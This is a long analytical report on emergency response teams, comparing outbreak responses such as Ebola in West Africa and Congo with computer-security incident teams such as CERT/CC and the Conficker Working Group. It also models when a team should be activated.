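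Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that already had staff in Guinea, was the first to raise the alarm. On 31 March it called the outbreak's geographical spread unprecedented. WHO's spokesman replied the next day that the outbreak was still relatively small. Cases fell for a while in the spring, which probably persuaded some officials that the danger was passing. On 21 June MSF described the epidemic as out of control and said it could not open enough treatment centres alone.

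WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, 140 days after the laboratory result. The United States announced a military mission in mid-September, and the United Nations set up its own emergency mission a few days later. According to del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues, the US Department of Defense eventually sent about 3,000 people, and MSF grew from roughly 60 workers in the first two weeks to more than 1,000 by the end of the year. The epidemic still infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,300. Much of the help arrived after it would have been most useful. The US military built 11 treatment centres in Liberia, but the epidemic there was already declining when the first one opened, and the 11 centres treated only 28 Ebola patients in total.

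Two independent reviews in 2015 blamed WHO for the delay. A panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam, concluded that WHO lacked both the capacity and the organisational culture to run an emergency operation. Staff warnings had not led to action, and no one in WHO's leadership had challenged governments early enough. A panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reached similar conclusions.

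Both panels also criticised governments. Most had not built the surveillance systems they had promised under the International Health Regulations, and many restricted travel and trade against WHO's advice, which gives the next affected country a reason not to report an outbreak. Responders gained people's trust too late, and some families hid patients or held funerals in secret. More foreign experts could not have solved that problem without local people to work with them.

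### Reforms and the Global Health Emergency Corps

WHO set up a contingency fund in 2015 to pay for the first weeks of a response before donors sent money. The next year it combined its emergency staff in one programme with a single chain of command. It also agreed standards for foreign medical teams, so that countries would know beforehand what a visiting field hospital would bring. The African Union opened its own public health agency, Africa CDC, in 2017.

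COVID-19 then showed that countries needed far more people than international networks could lend them. In response, WHO and its partners began developing the Global Health Emergency Corps in 2023. The corps is mainly meant to have each country train its own emergency workforce, with shared standards that let some of those people work abroad, and to connect the officials who would lead national responses. It is not a standing force of doctors. The partners first activated it in October 2024, for mpox, and rehearsed its use in a simulated pandemic in 2025.

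The corps seems a sensible answer to the reviews of 2015, since local people do most of the work in any outbreak. In eastern Congo between 2018 and 2020, WHO's 1,500 international staff worked with an estimated 16,000 local frontline workers. It will be hard to tell whether the corps itself makes a difference, though, because the countries that join enthusiastically are likely to be the ones that already take preparedness seriously.

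### The 7-1-7 target

Public-health agencies have better measurements of how quickly countries act. Resolve to Save Lives, an American organisation, promotes a target called 7-1-7. Global Health NOW (2026) describes it as detecting an outbreak within seven days of the first case, notifying the public health authorities within one day of detection, and completing the early response within seven days of notification. The last stage covers seven actions:

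- starting an investigation or sending a team
- analysing the cases and making a first assessment of the risk
- confirming the cause in a laboratory
- treating patients and preventing infection inside health facilities
- starting control measures in the community
- informing and involving the people affected
- setting up a way to coordinate everyone

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Later papers did the same for Liberia (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*) and Thailand (*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*).

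| | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Early response in 7 days | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Liberia, 2024–25 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Thailand, 2024–25 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The later figures are better, but the rows cover different diseases and places, so they do not show that adopting the target made anyone faster. Officials also chose which of the 41 events to include. When records lacked the date of a response action, Bochner and colleagues used the latest date they had, which can only make the response look quicker. In Thailand, only 827 of 1,435 events had complete dates, and 410 met the whole target. That is about half of the events with complete dates, but 29% of all events.

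Among the 41 events, problems with detection arose mostly in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Delays in response came more often from district or national offices, for example when nobody could release money. Viral haemorrhagic fevers had one of the best results, with 6 of 11 events meeting the whole target, while none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases met it. Viral haemorrhagic fevers include Ebola, although none of these events was Ebola, and officials may act faster when a disease frightens them.

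Coordination is a problem even with a disease as familiar as cholera. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Why cholera response can’t keep pace with detection* draws on 52 outbreaks and finds that coordination problems delayed nearly two-thirds of the responses.

Meeting the target does not prove that a team stopped an epidemic. Global Health NOW describes successes, such as El Salvador preventing a possible malaria resurgence in 2025. But some outbreaks die out on their own, and people who promote a target have little reason to collect examples of slow responses that did no harm.

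### Ebola in 2025 and 2026

Ebola teams did well in 2025. Uganda contained an outbreak of Sudan virus, a species with no approved vaccine, at 14 cases between January and April. In September Congo declared an outbreak in Kasai province of Zaire virus, the species that has an approved vaccine. That outbreak ended in December after 64 cases.

The outbreak in Ituri five months later went very differently. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) dates its start to February, but allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) reports that the exact date is still debated.

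| | West Africa | Eastern Congo |
|---|---|---|
| Likely first infection | December 2013 | February 2026 |
| Health authorities or WHO hear of a cluster | Mid-March 2014 | 5 May 2026 |
| Laboratory confirmation | 21 March 2014 | 15 May 2026 |
| WHO declares an emergency | 8 August 2014 | 17 May 2026 |

The response was prompt after confirmation. THISDAY's *WHO Intensifies Support to DRC’s Ebola Outbreak Response* (2026) reports that WHO delivered 11.5 tonnes of supplies within 72 hours, some from depots in Dakar and Nairobi. WHO and the Congolese health ministry had more than 35 experts and first responders in the field by 19 May. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues count about $1.9 billion in pledges within roughly six weeks, but Africa CDC complained on 28 May that some early pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in a week. Improvement since 2014 has been uneven. WHO took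 almost a year to declare an emergency in the 2018 outbreak.

A fast response after confirmation could not make up for the months lost before it. An outbreak that doubles every two weeks, as the confirmed count roughly did in June 2026, grows about 90-fold in three months, compared with about 40% in seven days, the target for detection. The true growth rate before confirmation is unknown, but Congo had 246 suspected cases when it declared the outbreak, about five times as many as West Africa had at the same point.

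Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). This is the second-largest Ebola outbreak ever. The response has made some progress. UN agencies and partners write in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) that most of the early centres of the outbreak are under control, and that the number of laboratories has grown from two to more than two dozen. But the country still reports 400 to 500 new cases a week, and two-thirds of confirmed deaths occur outside treatment centres.

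Contact tracing has largely failed in the Congo Ebola outbreak. The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026) cites ECDC's figure that teams were following 81.6% of identified contacts, but it also quotes Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, who said that more than 80% of new cases had not been listed as contacts. Even if the teams followed every listed contact perfectly, they would find fewer than 20% of new patients this way. By the earlier formula, tracing alone would stop the outbreak only if R were below 1.25. Most of the unlisted patients are people whom the teams cannot reach or who do not want to be found. WHO names insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

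Uganda and Nigeria did much better. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commends Uganda for controlling transmission rapidly, and International Medical Corps' *Ebola Outbreak, DRC and Region* (2026) reports a total of 20 cases and two deaths there. Nigeria had a single imported case in October, and all 62 of that patient's contacts completed quarantine. Unlike Ituri's health workers, both countries knew which virus to look for, and they did not have to work amid an armed conflict. But their success shows that ordinary control measures work against Bundibugyo virus, even without a vaccine.

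### Aid cuts and the US withdrawal from WHO

The United States began dismantling its aid agency, USAID, in early 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. USAID's funding for Congo fell from about $1.2 billion in the 2024 financial year to $715 million in 2025. In the last quarter of 2025 it was $67 million, 78% below the 2024 quarterly average. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues point out that this fall came only months before the virus began to spread undetected. They also cite former officials who said almost everyone on the USAID team for Uganda's 2025 Ebola outbreak had since lost their job.

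People who work in the area describe practical effects of the cuts. CARE's country director said the aid organisation had lost nearly a third of its budget, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Atul Gawande, a surgeon who used to run USAID's health programmes, said that protective equipment had sat in warehouses for months. The US State Department disputes that the cuts delayed detection, and one of its officials called WHO "a little late". WHO did wait ten days to make an announcement because it wanted a laboratory result.

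The best comparison is a 2012 outbreak of the same species in the Congolese town of Isiro. CDC already had a presence in the country, and its field laboratory reached Isiro within days. The outbreak ended after 59 cases. Ituri has an armed conflict, busy mining towns and far more movement of people than Isiro had, so Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues go too far in calling the contrast with 2026 "the closest thing to a controlled experiment". The unreliable tests would have caused some delay under any budget, and teams contained the Kasai outbreak after the cuts had begun. The cuts probably still slowed detection, because surveillance needs money for staff and vehicles, but nobody knows by how many weeks.

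Funding returned quickly once there was an emergency. By July, the United States had provided more than $370 million for the response and committed another $500 million. Staff were harder to replace. Prospect's *Ebola’s return is a warning the world should not ignore* (2026) reports that CDC lost hundreds of staff, including Ebola specialists. Japan Today's *CDC seeks staff for Ebola screening as outbreak response expands* (2026) describes an email asking for volunteers from outside CDC's usual pool of responders to screen travellers. GOARN also has less certain support from the agency that used to send it the most people.

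### Which features could transfer to unfamiliar catastrophes?

A trained organisation can take on a new danger if the work is similar enough. In July 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, the first time the disease had reached Nigeria. The country responded with experienced emergency managers and methods from its polio campaign, whose staff were used to tracking down families in a crowded city. Responders followed nearly 900 contacts, and the outbreak ended at 20 cases.

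GOARN's arrangements could transfer even further. A network of electrical engineers or food scientists could use the same kind of request, with the same understanding about who pays and who is in charge. Any team would also benefit from recording when an emergency began, when somebody noticed it and when each early action was complete. Reports of unusual events are also useful whatever the cause. The alert from Ituri described unexplained deaths, including those of health workers, and did not require anyone to have recognised the virus.

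Much of the rest depends on having seen the danger before. Congo had dealt with 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks, probably more than any other country, but its usual tests failed to detect a less common species of the virus, and its vaccine did not work against it. 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Zambia, where 60% of cholera events met the whole target, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards. With only 35 outbreaks in the data, the true gap could easily be smaller or larger. Contact tracing also depends on the danger passing between people slowly enough to follow. It was already poorly suited to COVID-19, which people often spread before they had symptoms.

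Frequent outbreaks also give teams skill and evidence. An EIS officer can expect to investigate several real outbreaks in two years, while someone on a team for geomagnetic storms could spend a whole career without seeing one. Bochner and colleagues could find the common causes of delay because they had 41 events to compare. A team for rare catastrophes will have to get experience from other emergencies, perhaps by lending its members to ordinary outbreak responses, as Langmuir did with his. Its members would learn to work quickly with a health ministry, but not how to recognize a failing power grid.

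## What does the record of computer-security response teams show?

Computer-security teams get more practice than almost any other emergency team, because attacks on computers never stop. Like ALERT and Sentinel, but unlike health ministries, they usually cannot give orders outside their own organisations, so when they discover an attack they have to persuade other people to act. This was already true in 1988, when the first large attack on the Internet led to the first of these teams.

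### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, research computers across the United States began to slow down because Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. It exploited two flaws in widely used software, guessed weak passwords, and used a feature that let some computers log in to each other without a password. The first reports came at 9 p.m. By early morning the worm had infected thousands of machines, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an investigation by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

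Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected, and no organisation was responsible for counting them. Newspapers reported about 6,000, a figure that apparently came from applying an estimated 10% infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet. Other sites did not necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

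University researchers did most of the work of stopping the worm. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes them working around the clock, meeting by speakerphone and sometimes wondering whether a file was a repair or another virus. By late Thursday, about a day after the first reports, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had published repairs for both flaws. Most sites were clean by Friday evening.

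The response was impressive for people with no plan, but GAO found that the lack of one caused problems. Users who noticed the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the Internet, which protected them but cut them off from news about the repairs. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting instructions and had no specialist who could judge between them. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected.

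The researchers were also lucky that the worm destroyed no files, though it wasted a great deal of computer and staff time. Experts told the auditors that a slightly different version could have erased files or stayed hidden for weeks, and two days might then have been far too slow.

### The CERT Coordination Center

Within weeks, DARPA, the US military research agency that sponsored the Internet, set up a computer emergency response team, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Slayton and Clarke, DARPA and the university began with only a "handshake agreement". The Defense Department announced the centre on 6 December, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time.

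Some of the first staff had no experience of computer security. They answered the phone at all hours, wrote down what had happened and passed it to someone who could analyse it. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, joined because she thought she could do the job, and later became a leader in helping other teams get started. A handbook for new teams from the late 1990s said that technical experience was desirable, but that willingness to follow procedures and deal professionally with callers mattered far more.

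CERT/CC also enlisted more than 100 outside specialists who were on call for problems in their own fields. ALERT's design is similar, but its volunteers had nothing to do while they waited. CERT/CC had real calls to answer from its first day, so it could learn which specialists were useful and keep in touch with them.

CERT/CC could make recommendations but had no authority to enforce them. Its staff knew they would have to earn enough credibility for people to listen. GAO supported the centre but thought the Internet also needed a group of government agencies to set security policy for the whole network.

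### Why one centre was not enough

DARPA intended CERT/CC as a prototype. The Internet was one of several computer networks, each with its own software and users. William Scherlis, who was involved in founding CERT/CC, told Communications of the ACM that the founders expected many such teams and knew that something would have to coordinate them. The US Department of Energy opened its own centre on 1 February 1989, according to LLNL's *1988 Morris worm*.

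In October 1989 another worm, called WANK, infected a different network. Specialists at several sites analysed it separately, and because of small errors in their work they didn't realise they were all studying the same program. Slayton and Clarke report that responders later thought a trusted way to share information would have saved time. In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed the network that became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Nine of the eleven belonged to the US government.

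Such a team is now usually called a computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. A CSIRT handles attacks and software flaws for a defined group of users, such as a company's staff. Many countries also have a national CSIRT. In Britain the National Cyber Security Centre does this job, according to BCS's *Transforming cyber incident response*. FIRST helps a team in one country find and trust the team responsible for a computer in another, but it does not command any of them. By 2018 it had 387 member teams in 83 countries (FIRST (2018)).

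Cooperation between computer-security response teams works largely because the teams need each other. In 1991 two hackers in Denmark tried to enter computers at NASA. NASA had no power over the Danish network, but it alerted CERT/CC and the Danish computing centre, which worked with the police to catch them. Denmark's research network then formed its own response team. A year later, hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA subsidised Australia's connection to the Internet, so the universities had a strong reason to stop the attacks. When the Australian government refused to fund a permanent team, the universities started one anyway.

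The network of response teams has no commander, so it depends heavily on trust. To join FIRST, a team needed a nomination from a member and the support of two-thirds of the steering committee. Much of the trust grew at closed technical meetings, often over dinner afterwards, which favoured people who lived nearby. Japan and Korea did not join until 1998. By 1996, companies made up 39% of members, and some people feared that competition and confidentiality agreements would stop companies from sharing information. Slayton and Clarke think this fear faded as people moved between universities, government and business.

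### The incident cycle

CSIRTs commonly divide an incident into six stages. Attacks on real networks show how each can go wrong:

| Stage | What the team does | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Lists computers, backs up data, decides who may disconnect what | In 1988 some sites did not know who managed their computers |
| Detect and analyse | Finds out whether an attack is happening and how it works | Several groups failed to see that they were studying the same WANK worm |
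| Contain | Isolates infected computers or blocks the attacker | Sites that disconnected in 1988 missed news of the repairs |
| Remove | Deletes the attacker's programs and closes the flaw | Intruders in late 1988 left extra accounts so that they could return |
| Recover | Restores data and reconnects computers | Infected USB drives could bring the Conficker worm back into cleaned networks |
| Learn | Reviews what happened and changes the plan | A month after the Morris worm, several software makers had not repaired the flaws it used |

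The stages overlap. A team often has to start containing an attack before fully understanding it, and may discover a second infected computer while cleaning the first. A company can disconnect its own computers without outside consent, but its staff may lose hours looking for a manager if they have not agreed beforehand who can make that decision.

### Coordinated disclosure

Repairing a flaw in one organisation's computers doesn't protect others who use the same software. Publishing the flaw before a repair exists would tell attackers where to look, so under coordinated disclosure the discoverer first tells the software's maker privately, directly or through a coordinator. Houle (2007), in *FIRST*, lists this kind of coordination among CERT/CC's original roles. The maker gets time to write a repair, usually with a deadline, and then everyone involved publishes the flaw and the repair together.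 If several companies' products share the flaw, the coordinator tries to get all of them ready for the same day.

Events soon after the Morris worm show why the timing matters. In October 1988 the Berkeley group had sent out a fix for a flaw in a file-transfer program, but other makers of similar software had not. In November and December, intruders used the flaw to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and at MITRE, a non-profit research company. Livermore had fixed its Berkeley software but was still waiting for another maker's fix. MITRE had fixed many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found.

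Some of the delay was hard to avoid. One large company told GAO that a single flaw could require about 12 different repairs for its computers, and that it had to check each repair for new mistakes.

Teams also need to know when they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE now runs Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared list that gives each known flaw a number. Security companies, software makers and CSIRTs around the world use these numbers in their warnings and tools.

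Even a prompt repair does little if people don't install it. On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an emergency repair for a flaw in Windows instead of waiting for its usual monthly update. A worm called Conficker began exploiting the flaw four weeks later. In January 2009 one security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the repair.

### The Conficker coalition

The Conficker worm spread too fast for any committee to stop it. On 20 November 2008, a research network that monitored attacks was detecting about 3,000 infected computers an hour, nearly all of them carrying older malicious programs. By nine the next morning it was detecting 115,000 an hour. The number had grown 38-fold in 15 hours, doubling about every three hours. The coalition against Conficker began to organise ten weeks later, in late January, and concentrated on keeping the worm's author from using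 the computers it had already infected.

Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 Internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could send a command by registering just one of them. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could predict the addresses and register or block them first. A security company, FireEye, had recently tried this against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. It succeeded for about two weeks, then could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control.

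The coalition became the Conficker Working Group. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, lists 30 member organisations. They included Microsoft, several makers of anti-virus software, university researchers and the companies that ran address endings such as .com and .org. ICANN, which coordinates Internet addresses worldwide, may have been the most important member. It waived its registration fees, which removed the problem that had stopped FireEye. China also agreed fairly quickly to block the addresses ending in .cn.

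In response, the author released a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread across the domain endings of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the organisations that ran those endings to help. ICANN had never tried to contact all of them in an emergency. One organisation accused it of making threats, and a few said that their national laws did not allow the blocking, but the vast majority cooperated. When the new version began contacting these addresses on 1 April 2009, the group had blocked them all.

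The work left almost no room for error. The group had to block 250 addresses a day, or 7,500 a month. Even if it missed only one in 10,000, it would have had about a 53% chance of missing at least one in a given month. It missed two or three in March, which allowed some infected computers to upgrade to the new version. By April, nearly a million had upgraded in total.

Missing an address would have mattered less with the new version, because each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so a single one would have reached about 1% of the computers that day. But the computers could also pass updates directly to each other, which blocking addresses could not prevent. In early April, someone used this route to install spam software and a fake anti-virus program.

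### What the coalition failed to do

Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the coalition had prevented Conficker's author from using the infected computers for a major attack. They may be right, but the April update shows that the author still controlled some of the computers. The author may never have planned a major attack. Some analysts thought Conficker was a distraction or a test of the defenders, and others thought the publicity had scared the author off.

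The coalition failed to clean the infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, its two earliest versions remained on five to thirteen million machines. Members called the cleanup an "absolute failure". Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author, but nobody had publicly identified that person by the time of the study.

The group did best where its own members could act. The company that ran .org could block any .org address, but no member could make millions of people update Windows. Many of the infected computers were in countries where people often used pirated copies of Windows and were less likely to install updates. The group also relied on Internet providers to warn their customers, and reached those providers mostly through personal contacts.

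Governments contributed little. One member described US government participation as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", though the government funded the research institute that analysed much of the worm. Officials joined the mailing lists and read what the group had learned, but rarely shared anything in return.

The study's recommendations are useful for anyone designing an ad hoc team:

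- Agree early on the goal and on how to make decisions.
- Expect a long effort, and rotate the work so that volunteers do not burn out.
- Hire two or three people to manage tasks, and leave most of the expert work to volunteers.
- Have mailing lists, chat rooms and rules for sharing data ready beforehand.
- Divide a large group into smaller ones, but keep them in contact.

The second recommendation came from a technical task that would have taken at least six months, which nobody started because they expected the whole effort to end sooner. The fifth came from a mailing list that had grown to at least 300 people by late March, too many to make decisions together. Some members worried that the worm's author was reading the list.

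None of the members recommended a permanent organisation to handle all such threats, because they thought the next threat would require a different group. But one estimated that 80% to 90% of the coalition's members would also appear in other efforts of this kind. Coalitions that depend on the same people may not all be able to work at once. One member thought a criminal program called Zeus had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

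### Do response teams make incidents shorter?

Most of the evidence comes from people who took part. Microsoft wrote *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (CircleID, 2009), and ICANN's security team produced *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010). The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the coalition, and core members then reviewed the draft and helped write the recommendations. They were frank about several failures, but none of these accounts can show what would have happened without the group. The closest comparison is the Srizbi botnet, whose operators returned when the blocking stopped. This suggests that blocking works while it lasts, although Conficker and Srizbi had different owners and purposes.

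Organisations with a CSIRT are also hard to compare with those without one. A new team will probably find previously unnoticed intrusions, so recorded incidents may rise even as security improves. Organisations that can afford a team can usually afford better software too. Many victims have commercial reasons to keep an attack quiet, so researchers see an incomplete and probably unrepresentative sample.

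Most sites removed the Morris worm within two days without a response team, so a team could have saved them two days at most. It might have saved weeks at the sites that stayed offline because they could not tell which repairs to trust. Spafford writes in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the disruption lasted many days. A single trusted phone number would almost certainly have helped, and organisations would hardly have kept paying for CSIRTs for decades if the teams were useless. But neither point shows how much a team shortens a typical incident.

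### Cuts and funding scares since 2025

In the United States, much of this work now depends on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (April 2025) reported that CISA was facing deep cuts to its budget and staff.

The country had already lost its main body for learning from large incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in February 2022, brought together officials and private experts to investigate major attacks and recommend changes. One review examined a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025 the new administration removed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board. In a memo, the acting secretary described this as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according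 to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Four senators asked the department in May to re-establish the board, according to *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner. CSIRTs can still review their own incidents, but a company's team is less likely to publish a harsh judgement of its employer.

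On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the government contract funding the CVE list would expire the next day and that MITRE would then stop adding new flaws to the list. CISA extended the contract that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million, and the extension lasted 11 months.

CISA later said that there had been "no funding issue", only a contract administration problem. That is hard to reconcile with what MITRE's Yosry Barsoum said in The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025), that the agency had "identified incremental funding" to keep the work going. Whatever the cause, security teams around the world had one day's warning that they might lose a service they used constantly.

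The danger seems to have passed for now. The programme's board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO (2026). *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching expiry date. Brumfield's unnamed sources say that the list now has a protected place in CISA's budget. But it still has one main sponsor, and most of the teams that depend on it have no say in that sponsor's decisions.

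### Learning from frequent small incidents

Like outbreak teams, computer-security teams can practise on a constant supply of small incidents, which is the main difference between their work and the response to a global catastrophe. The Conficker coalition got its method from the failed attempt against Srizbi a few months earlier. Analysts had taken apart two versions of Conficker when the much harder third one appeared, and they published a first analysis of it within about two weeks. Several members of the coalition thought an analysis that took six months would have come far too late.

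Mistakes were also easy to correct. The coalition sometimes shut down a legitimate website by accident, and restored it when the owner complained. A company can usually rebuild a damaged computer from a backup. But a team that wrongly tells a government to delay closing its borders may be unable to undo the result.

Constant practice does not prepare a team for everything. The coalition had years of experience with malicious software but almost none with persuading over 100 national organisations to act together, so ICANN had to improvise the diplomacy. A team for global catastrophes would probably face the same problem, but without an earlier failure as harmless as Srizbi to learn from.

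## When should a team be activated?

Computer-security teams seldom have to decide whether to start work, because there is nearly always an attack to deal with. A team for global catastrophes would spend most of its time waiting, and somebody would have to decide when to activate it. If the team acts on every rumour, its members will burn out and the officials it advises will lose patience, but if it waits until nobody doubts the danger, it will usually be too late to achieve much.

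### Comparing the cost with the loss averted

Suppose that activating the team costs C, and that activation averts a loss of L if the emergency is real. If p is the probability that it is real, the expected benefit is pL. The team should activate when this is greater than C, which means when

p > C/L

For example, two weeks of work by 30 reservists might cost about $200,000. If that work would avert a loss of $100 million, the threshold is a probability of 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Of every 500 activations at exactly this probability, 499 would on average be false alarms. The 500 activations would cost $100 million in total, the same amount the one useful activation would save. The team would often activate at higher probabilities, so a smaller share of its activations would be false alarms, but anyone who adopts the rule still has to accept many of them.

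L is only the part of the loss that the team would prevent. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and activation would reduce that by 0.01%, L is $100 million. Sentinel's estimate of its own impact showed how uncertain this share is. If the true share is ten times smaller, the threshold rises to 2%.

### Why most alarms would be false

The team also has to estimate p, usually from a warning system. Suppose a certain kind of emergency happens once every ten years on average, and forecasters decide each week whether to raise the alarm. They raise it in 90% of the weeks when an emergency is starting and in 1% of all other weeks.

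Ten years contain about 520 weeks. The one real emergency produces 0.9 alarms on average, and the other 519 weeks produce about 5.2 false alarms. So only about 15% of alarms are real (0.9 of every 6.1). It is easy to guess a figure nearer 90% by overlooking how many ordinary weeks there are. For the same reason, better sensitivity hardly helps. Catching every emergency would raise the share of real alarms only to 16%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 63%.

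Even so, 15% is far above the threshold of 0.2%, so the team should activate every time. The probability of an emergency in a random week is 1 in 520, just below the threshold, so a team that ignored its forecasters and activated every week for ten years would nearly break even, spending $104 million to avert $100 million in losses. If these numbers are roughly right, the money spent on a false alarm hardly matters, and any case for activating less often has to rest on other drawbacks.

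### Attention and credibility

If each activation takes a week, 500 activations would take almost ten years of continuous work. No reservist with another job could do that, and few employers would release someone for a sixth activation after five false alarms.

The other is credibility. Let K be the harm that a false alarm does to later responses. The team should then activate when pL > C + (1 − p)K, which gives

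p > (C + K)/(L + K)

If a false alarm makes officials 5% less likely to act on the next real warning, and acting on that warning would avert $100 million, K is $5 million. This raises the threshold from 0.2% to about 5%, so the team should accept about 19 false alarms for each real emergency instead of 499.

The 5% is invented, and evidence about the real effect is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation order had made people less likely to leave the next time. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people had to decide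 whether to treat roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made little difference to whether they followed advice, but telling them the probability of freezing helped.

Weather warnings are common enough for people to learn how often they are wrong. Few people will have that experience with warnings of global catastrophe, so one conspicuous mistake might do more damage to trust. WHO's experience may be an example. In 2009 it declared an emergency over a new strain of influenza that turned out milder than many had feared, and European politicians accused it of exaggerating. Some observers think this made it hesitate over Ebola five years later, which is plausible, though it also had other reasons to hesitate.

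### Judgement: WHO's emergency declarations

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) has no numerical threshold. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) still defines one as an "extraordinary event" that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. A committee of experts advises WHO's head, who decides whether to declare one.

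WHO did not declare the West African Ebola emergency until August 2014, when more than 900 people had died. Internal emails that the Associated Press later published show that in June senior officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries, harm their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Some of these harms from activation were real, because governments did restrict travel after the declaration. But the officials seem to have given them far more weight than the harm from delay.

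WHO moved much faster on COVID-19. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree. It asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, because the only choice was between a full emergency and none. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought he could have done so a week earlier, but it was more troubled that many governments did little until March. A declaration lets WHO issue temporary recommendations, but the regulations define these as "non-binding advice". An earlier declaration would have achieved little in countries that had not decided beforehand how they would respond.

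The amended regulations took effect in September 2025, although 11 countries, including the United States, rejected them. They add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which Think Global Health presents as an answer to the slow response to COVID-19. To qualify, a PHEIC must involve a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- it is spreading widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
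- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, fair and better coordinated international action across whole governments and societies

The words "at high risk" allow WHO to declare a pandemic emergency before the worst has happened. But every pandemic emergency must also be a PHEIC, so the new level does not let WHO raise the first alarm any earlier. Governments rejected an "early action alert" for less serious events, which might have allowed an earlier alarm.

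Using judgement lets WHO act on incomplete evidence. When it declared the Ebola emergency in Congo in May 2026, laboratories had confirmed only eight cases. A formula that required confirmed deaths would probably have triggered the declaration much later.

### A formula: the World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank had tried such a formula. After the West African Ebola epidemic, it set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to poor countries quickly. In 2017 it sold bonds to investors and made similar contracts, called swaps, with insurers. Donor governments paid the premiums. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors and insurers would lose some or all of their money, and the affected countries would receive it as grants.

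Investors would not accept a contract that let the World Bank take their money whenever it thought an outbreak looked serious. They needed conditions that an outsider could check. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the conditions for a coronavirus were:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank
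- more than one country had at least 20 deaths
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases
- cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially

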